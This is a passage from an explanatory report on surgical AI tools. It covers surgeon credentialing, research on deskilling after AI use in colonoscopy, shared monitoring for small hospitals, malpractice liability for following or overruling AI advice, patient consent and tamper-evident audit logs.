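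A surgeon who uses the risk model should know which patients the developer tested it on, what value it uses when information is missing, and that it performed badly in patients with kidney disease. A surgeon who uses an overlay should have seen recordings of it failing in smoke, bleeding and scarring. The hospital could then give the surgeon a short test with deliberately seeded errors, and repeat it after any update that changes the tool's errors.

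Credentialing clinicians for all 20 tools would take a lot of time and could be reduced to online quizzes. Hospitals should reserve the full process for tools whose errors can cause serious harm before anyone else can notice, such as overlays and robots. Even a well-trained surgeon can use a tool on a patient it wasn't designed for. For example, Hashimoto and colleagues describe how a certified clinician might use a tool developed for Crohn's disease on a patient with ulcerative colitis, a similar bowel disease. They therefore want developers to build limits into the software as well.

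### Evidence on loss of skill

Surgeons who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI marks possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and three were general surgeons. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors used it in some procedures but not in others.

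The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The finding is worrying but far from conclusive. Patients were not randomised to the two periods, and the mix of patients changed. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review, adds that seasonal variation could explain some of the fall. It reports no other direct evidence that AI erodes clinicians' skills.

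Later work is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

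| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain from before the AI was introduced to after it was removed largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few procedures in the last period, which raised the group's average.

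Pedersen and colleagues point out that the studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. AI might therefore make doctors less observant while they are used to having it, and the effect might fade once they stop using it. If so, a hospital should be most concerned about sudden AI failures.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in doctors' performance in unaided colonoscopies over three years at one centre. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, notes that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while weaker ones did not change. The study team included developers of the AI. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years with or without AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

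These results apply only partly to surgery. Watching a colonoscopy screen for growths resembles searching a scan or watching live video for a bile duct, so a surgeon who always operates with an overlay might become less observant without it. The studies did not test cutting, stitching or taking over from a robot. In one experiment that did test a manual skill, *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees used a surgical robot to practise stitching kidney wounds on a training model. Those who had practised with AI showing them an expert's movements still performed better than the others when they worked without it. But they were learning a new skill, so the result does not show whether experienced surgeons would lose skills they already have.

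### Learning to operate without AI

Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced surgeons because they might never develop a skill at all. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, worry that a trainee who always sees the AI's plan first will learn to check answers but not to produce them. They recommend that trainees make their own diagnosis and plan before seeing the AI's, then explain what it added and where it might be wrong. They also propose regular "AI-off" assessments, which they compare with aviation, where the American regulator tells pilots to keep up their manual flying skills. The article is an editorial, and nobody has shown that such assessments preserve surgical skill. But the assessments would cost little and would at least show which trainees depend on the AI.

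In gallbladder surgery, trainees could name the duct and artery before the overlay comes on, as suggested earlier for every surgeon. Showing the overlay only to the trainee may protect the patient but could hinder learning if the trainee sees the labels from the start.

A hospital could also test all its surgeons once or twice a year on recorded operations shown without the overlay. If overlays turn out to prevent injuries, this would be safer for patients than testing unaided skill by turning off the overlay during real operations.

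### Small hospitals and shared registries

A small hospital may have no statistician or AI expert, and it also has too few patients to detect drift. If it performs 50 operations in six months, the risk model might predict 4 complications. If 6 occur, the ratio of observed to predicted complications is 1.5, higher than at the large hospital, but chance alone would produce 6 or more over a fifth of the time. The small hospital would need five years to reach 40 expected complications, while ten such hospitals could reach that number in six months by pooling their results.

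Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals lack the money and technical staff to oversee AI alone. They propose partnerships with surgical societies, insurers and other hospitals, and suggest using the societies' existing databases to look for drift. To detect drift, a database would have to record the tool's output, its version and the surgeon's decision as well as the patient's outcome.

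Radiology is further ahead. In 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) began to recognise practices that meet its standards for managing AI. Its Assess-AI registry monitors how tools perform in real use and compares each site with others nationwide, according to AHRA's *ARCH-AI Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging*. The college also has a calculator that predicts how a product will perform given how common a disease is among a practice's patients. Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, reports that the college launched a full accreditation programme in December 2026, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027.

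Surgical societies could test surgeons as well as software. A society could run one large seeded-error test for each overlay, with surgeons from many hospitals, and publish the share of errors they caught. A small hospital would then only need to check that the tool suits its own patients and equipment. The society should not take money from the manufacturer for the test.

Shared monitoring cannot replace every local check. If one hospital's laboratory changes the units of a blood test, the tool's predictions there could be badly wrong while the pooled results look normal. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission's leaders designed their certification to suit small rural clinics as well as large health systems. The guidance behind it lets hospitals use their existing safety committees and rely on suppliers for some of the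 monitoring. Suppliers can spot technical faults quickly, but they have a commercial reason to play them down, so the hospital should receive the raw results. The hospital also needs a named person who checks the inputs and can switch the tool off. A hospital that cannot spare anyone for this should not use the tool to guide patients' care.

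## Liability and patient consent

If an AI tool contributes to an injury despite the hospital's checks, the patient may sue the surgeon, the hospital, the developer or all three. Hashimoto and colleagues note that there is little formal legal precedent. Lawyers therefore have to apply general malpractice law, which courts developed for decisions people made without AI.

### Negligence and the standard of care

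Most malpractice claims allege negligence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that patients in the United States and Germany generally have to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused their injury by doing so. A surgeon clearly owes a duty to a patient on the operating table, so most disputes concern breach and causation.

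A surgeon breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of skill and care that a reasonably competent surgeon in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. An injury alone does not prove a breach, because some complications follow competent operations. In the United States, a jury usually decides whether the surgeon met the standard, after hearing from experts hired by each side. German judges rely mainly on independent, court-appointed experts.

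### Following or rejecting AI advice

Courts judge whether the surgeon's decision was reasonable, not whether the AI was right. The table shows how they would probably apply this standard to a surgeon using an AI tool.

| The surgeon | Exposure while the tool is new | Exposure once the tool is customary |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | Low, even if an unavoidable complication occurs | Low |
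| Follows wrong advice | High if a careful surgeon would have noticed the error | Perhaps lower, but still high if the error was easy to notice |
| Rejects right advice | Moderate, since the surgeon can point to usual practice | High without a good reason |
| Rejects wrong advice | Low, since the decision probably prevented harm | Low |

If an overlay labels the main bile duct "cystic duct" and the surgeon cuts it, the surgeon probably could not avoid liability by blaming the software. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, courts have held doctors liable for relying on wrong guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors must verify critical information themselves. However, *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, which reviews European Union law, says that physicians are not liable for a device's technical errors as such.

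Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a surgeon who cuts the main bile duct after an AI overlay labels it correctly would look worse than one who makes the same mistake without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged invented cases against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when they read nothing about AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

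Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist's defense. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants were told how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment with 282 participants, in which the AI flagged a scan but the radiologist found no bleed. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect clinicians in court as well as reduce over-reliance.

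These results could still push surgeons towards following advice they doubt. Suppose a surgeon is 55% sure that the AI is wrong, and either mistake would harm the patient equally. Overruling the AI is then better for the patient. But suppose also that, as in the brain bleed case, the surgeon would lose 75% of lawsuits after overruling the AI when it was right and 50% after following it when it was wrong. If every mistake led to a lawsuit, overruling the AI would carry a 0.45 × 75%, or about 34%, chance of losing one, and following it would carry a 0.55 × 50%, or about 28%, chance. The surgeon would have to be more than 60% sure that the AI was wrong before overruling it carried the lower legal risk. Real lawsuits are much rarer, but the incentive would be the same.

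Treatment recommendations produced a similar but weaker pattern. Tacconelli and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was after the doctor consulted an AI about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every case.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
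|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Accepting and rejecting a nonstandard dose were rated about the same in all three groups, which does not support legal scholars' worry that malpractice law would deter doctors from following unusual AI advice. The American results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenario. However, American participants rated doctors lower for giving the standard dose when the AI had advised against it (5.03) than when it had agreed (5.45). Giving standard care may therefore protect a surgeon less from liability when an AI has recommended something else.

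None of these experiments reproduced a real trial, in which jurors hear experts and discuss the case, and none involved an operation. The average ratings in the dose experiment were all above the midpoint of the scale.

### When a tool becomes customary

A surgeon could eventually be negligent for not using AI. Cahill and colleagues argue that a surgeon who misreads the anatomy and injures a bile duct may breach the standard of care if a reasonable surgeon would have used an available tool that could have improved the decision. A surgeon who operates without an AI overlay today is probably not negligent for that reason, because no study has yet shown that overlays reduce bile duct injuries.

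The standard of care would probably change gradually. *Artificial Intelligence in Head and Neck Surgical Oncology* expects it to evolve as tools become more widely validated, so surgeons could be liable either for failing to adopt a better tool or for relying on its mistakes. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that this could pressure physicians to defer to AI against their own judgement.

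A tool's popularity alone should not determine whether surgeons have to use it. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that courts in both countries now ask what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available, not only what doctors usually do. A small hospital that cannot afford an overlay would have some defence, and a surgeon could argue that a popular overlay had never reduced injuries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* proposes a sensible principle that a tool should carry more weight when the evidence for it is stronger and when it fits the patient more closely. Under that principle, a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-validated tool without good reason may be as irresponsible as one who follows it uncritically.

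### Developer, hospital and surgeon

Hashimoto and colleagues divide the risks of surgical AI into those that come from the system, its user and its deployment in a hospital. Each has a matching legal duty.

| Source of risk | Example from Hashimoto and colleagues | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| System | Software identifies events in surgery with 98% accuracy but misses bleeding behind smoke | The developer must design and test the tool properly and warn users about its limits |
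| User | A surgeon applies a risk score for planned hernia repair to an emergency trauma patient | The surgeon must meet the standard of care and not follow advice blindly |
| Deployment | A tool gets worse over time and the hospital has no audit that would detect it | The hospital must vet, update and monitor the tool, and withdraw it if it performs badly |

A developer may use its contract to disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the developer's losses, so a hospital should check for these clauses before buying a tool.

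Several failures can contribute to one injury. Hashimoto and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every safeguard is a slice with holes and harm reaches the patient when the holes line up. In their example of a bile duct injury, the developer is responsible for two failures, the hospital for two and the surgeon for one. For the woman with gallstones, the five failures might be:

1. The developer trained the overlay on very few inflamed gallbladders.
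2. The manual does not mention this.
3. The hospital did not test the overlay on its own difficult cases.
4. The hospital's training showed surgeons only easy operations.
5. The surgeon accepted a wrong label and cut without achieving the critical view of safety.

Each of these could count as a cause if avoiding it alone would have prevented the injury, but the patient would still have to prove that each was a breach. The surgeon is the most exposed to liability, because a careful surgeon would try to achieve the critical view with or without an overlay, and would stop if that was impossible. The developer could be liable for a poorly tested product or for failing to warn. If the manual had contained a clear warning that the hospital did not pass on to its surgeons, the hospital would bear more of the blame.

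The failures also affect each other. A surgeon who has seen the overlay work only in easy operations is more likely to trust it in a hard one. If the patient sues only the surgeon, the first four failures may remain uncorrected for the next patient.

### Whom people hold responsible

Surgeons seem largely willing to accept responsibility when they use AI. *Surgeons' perspectives on liability for the use of artificial intelligence* (Duffourc, Møllebæk and colleagues, 2025) reports on six online focus groups in which 18 surgeons, 11 from the European Union and seven from the United States, discussed scenarios about a bowel operation. The surgeons accepted responsibility and doubted that manufacturers would be liable. They also recognised that AI might change the standard of care and thought it important to inform patients. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks, so these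 views may not be typical.

In an American survey published in 2021, the public was more likely than physicians to think that physicians should be responsible for an error in care that involved AI (66.0% against 57.3%). Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the vendor responsible (43.8% against 32.9%), and likewise the healthcare organisation (29.2% against 22.6%). The percentages for each group add up to more than 100, so many people in both groups must have blamed more than one party.

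In *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, most consultant surgeons, surgical trainees and medical students in Ireland also said that several parties should share the primary responsibility for complications. Among trainees, 71.1% were moderately to extremely concerned about liability, while 64.3% of consultants had slight concern or none.

These findings are compatible, because a surgeon can accept responsibility for the decision to cut and still think the developer should pay for a defective overlay.

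### Blaming the person who cannot inspect the system

Calling the surgeon the final decision-maker can place the blame on the person least able to inspect the software. The developer has the training data and test results, and the hospital can compare the tool's performance across hundreds of patients, but the surgeon may have only a coloured label and a few seconds to decide. The cardiothoracic ethics review warns against making surgeons solely responsible for failures in software design, hospital deployment or regulation.

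One argument for making a single person responsible is that it protects patients, because people who share responsibility may each assume that someone else has checked. A patient under anaesthetic needs one person who will stop the operation when something looks wrong. Jacobs makes the related point that the adoption of cars forced people to assign responsibility for safety clearly.

Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different kinds of responsibility. One person should have the authority to stop an operation, but several parties can share the cost of an injury. The four conditions for meaningful oversight suggest how to divide it:

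- **Information:** The developer should answer for limits that it knew about, or should have found, and did not disclose.
- **Time:** The hospital should answer for a schedule that leaves no time to check. The developer should answer for warnings that come too late.
- **Competence:** The hospital should answer for poor training, and the surgeon for using a tool without completing it.
- **Authority:** The hospital should answer if it discouraged the surgeon from overruling the tool.

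If all four conditions were met, the surgeon should be responsible for the decision. A surgeon who knows that one is unmet and relies on the tool anyway should also bear some of the blame, having had the option of operating without it. But a surgeon whose navigation screen shows a wrong but plausible position, as the TruDi lawsuits allege, may have no way of knowing that a condition is unmet.

When the surgeon, hospital and developer share liability, an injured patient may face three defendants who blame each other, and may lack the technical evidence to prove who is at fault. To avoid this, the hospital could compensate the patient first and then recover money from the developer or the surgeon's insurer.

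Responsibility may also shift as tools do more on their own. *A Delphi consensus statement for digital surgery* cites guidance from the American Medical Association that the creators of autonomous AI should assume liability. The guidance is reasonable for a robot that works alone but would be harder to apply to one that a surgeon supervises.

### What to tell patients before surgery

Before a patient consents to an operation, the surgeon must explain the procedure, its benefits and risks, and the reasonable alternatives. AI becomes part of that discussion when it changes any of these.

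Hashimoto and colleagues advise surgeons to explain what the AI does, how they can check and overrule it, and what training and experience they have with it. The discussion should probably also cover malfunctions, bias and privacy risks. Patients should be told how their care might differ without the AI. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that if hospitals introduce certification for specific tools, a surgeon who lacks it and does not tell the patient could breach informed consent, even if the operation met the standard of care.

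*How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* (Chappell and Teven, 2023) applies similar advice to an invented case. A woman with severe swelling after breast cancer treatment is considering an operation in which an AI-assisted robot would do some parts automatically. Chappell and Teven say that her surgeon should explain when those parts occur and what the surgeon will be doing during them. The surgeon should also tell her what is still unknown about the results, and offer both open surgery and the robot without AI. If she refuses the AI even after evidence shows that it gives better results, the surgeon should respect her choice and, if necessary, refer her to a colleague who is more comfortable with the older method.

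Patients seem to want this information. Digestive Cancers Europe's *Understanding AI in Colorectal Surgery* describes interviews with 19 people who had had bowel surgery about software that predicts leaks from the bowel. They were positive about the software but wanted clear communication about its use and wanted the surgeon to have the final say.

The objection is that too much disclosure burdens patients. If the surgeon spent three minutes on each of the five tools in the gallbladder case, the patient would hear 15 minutes about software and might remember less about the risk of bile duct injury. Some patients expect AI to be infallible and others fear it, so a brief mention could also mislead them.

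A better approach is to give details only about tools that could change the operation, its risks or the patient's choice.

| Tool | What the patient should hear |
|---|---|
| Robot that cuts or clips by itself | Which steps it performs, who supervises, how the surgeon takes over, and the alternatives |
| Overlay or navigation that guides cutting | What it shows, when it can be wrong and how the surgeon checks it |
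| Risk score used to decide on surgery | The estimate, how uncertain it is and that software produced it |
| Scan software or chart summary that a clinician checks | A general notice that the hospital uses such tools |
| Ambient scribe | A general notice and a request to record the conversation |

Background tools can also cause serious harm, for example by omitting a blood thinner from a patient's record. Asking the patient directly which drugs she takes would help more than warning her about this risk, since the warning would not help her choose between operations.

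Texas Senate Bill 1188 already requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. In Europe, according to the neuro-oncology review, doctors who use a new and untested method must inform patients in detail about its risks. That duty would presumably weaken as a tool became established, but surgeons might then have to explain why they were not using it.

Consent to treatment should also be separate from permission to reuse data. A patient who agrees to the use of an overlay during surgery has not necessarily agreed to let its developer train new software on her video. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the American privacy law HIPAA does not restrict disclosure of de-identified records. European law still covers data that could reasonably identify the patient.

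### Records that can trace fault

To establish who was at fault, investigators need the same details that a useful error report contains, such as the software version and the output as the surgeon saw it. They also need the exact time of each event and the reason for any override.

Suppose a log shows that version 4.1 of an overlay correctly labelled the main bile duct at 10:42:07 and the surgeon cut it at 10:42:15. The surgeon had eight seconds to react and would have to explain the cut. If the label appeared only at 10:42:14, the surgeon had one second, less than the 3.5 seconds assumed earlier for noticing, judging and stopping. The software's delay would then be a more likely cause. If version 4.2 had corrected that delay three months before, the hospital would have to explain why it had not installed the update. The overlay and video clocks must agree for these comparisons to be reliable,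 because an error of a few seconds could lead to the wrong party being blamed.

A surgeon cannot type a reason during an operation, but can say it aloud for the recording. If the surgeon adds the reason later, the log should show when, since knowledge of the outcome may have influenced it.

In *Auditable medical AI in surgery*, Mastari (2026) proposes that the software should also record every time it declines to answer, and why. Each entry would contain a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone altered an old entry, its code would no longer match the one in the next entry. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every code, so an outside organisation should hold a copy of the latest one. The method reveals tampering but cannot show that the original entries were accurate. The software could save important events in the background to avoid slowing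 live guidance. Mastari runs a company that developed specifications for such systems, and the article presents no clinical data.

### How logs could harm surgeons

Surgeons have good reasons to worry about these records. The Delphi panel identified the use of surgical data to determine negligence as an important issue. Cahill and colleagues warn that reviewers who know about an injury can pause the video and see a danger that was not obvious during the operation. Software could later mark anatomy that no unaided surgeon could realistically have recognised. They call this a "liability trap", because the law requires reasonable, not superhuman, performance.

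A lawyer could also use a surgeon's past overrides selectively. At the rates in the Morais experiment, a surgeon who saw 1,000 suggestions would reject 219 correct ones. Out of context, those rejections could look like a habit of ignoring safety advice, even if most only led the surgeon to take another look. Surgeons who expected this might stop overruling the tool, or stop using it.

Fairer review would reduce the problem. Experts could watch the recording with the overlay as the surgeon saw it, stop before the injury and say what they would do next. They could also review a mix of uneventful operations and ones that ended in injury, without being told which were which. Jurors should learn the tool's error rate, since mock jurors who were told it were more sympathetic to the radiologist.

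Hospitals should also keep reports meant for learning separate from logs that may be used as evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI Adverse Event Problem Nobody Is Talking About* calls for a mandatory, confidential registry of AI errors that protects honest reporting. Confidentiality makes sense for a surgeon's account of a near miss, but it should not cover the log, because the patient generally has to prove the breach and may not be able to without it. The hospital should hold its own complete copy of the log. Otherwise, both the patient and the surgeon would depend on a developer that might be a defendant in the same case.
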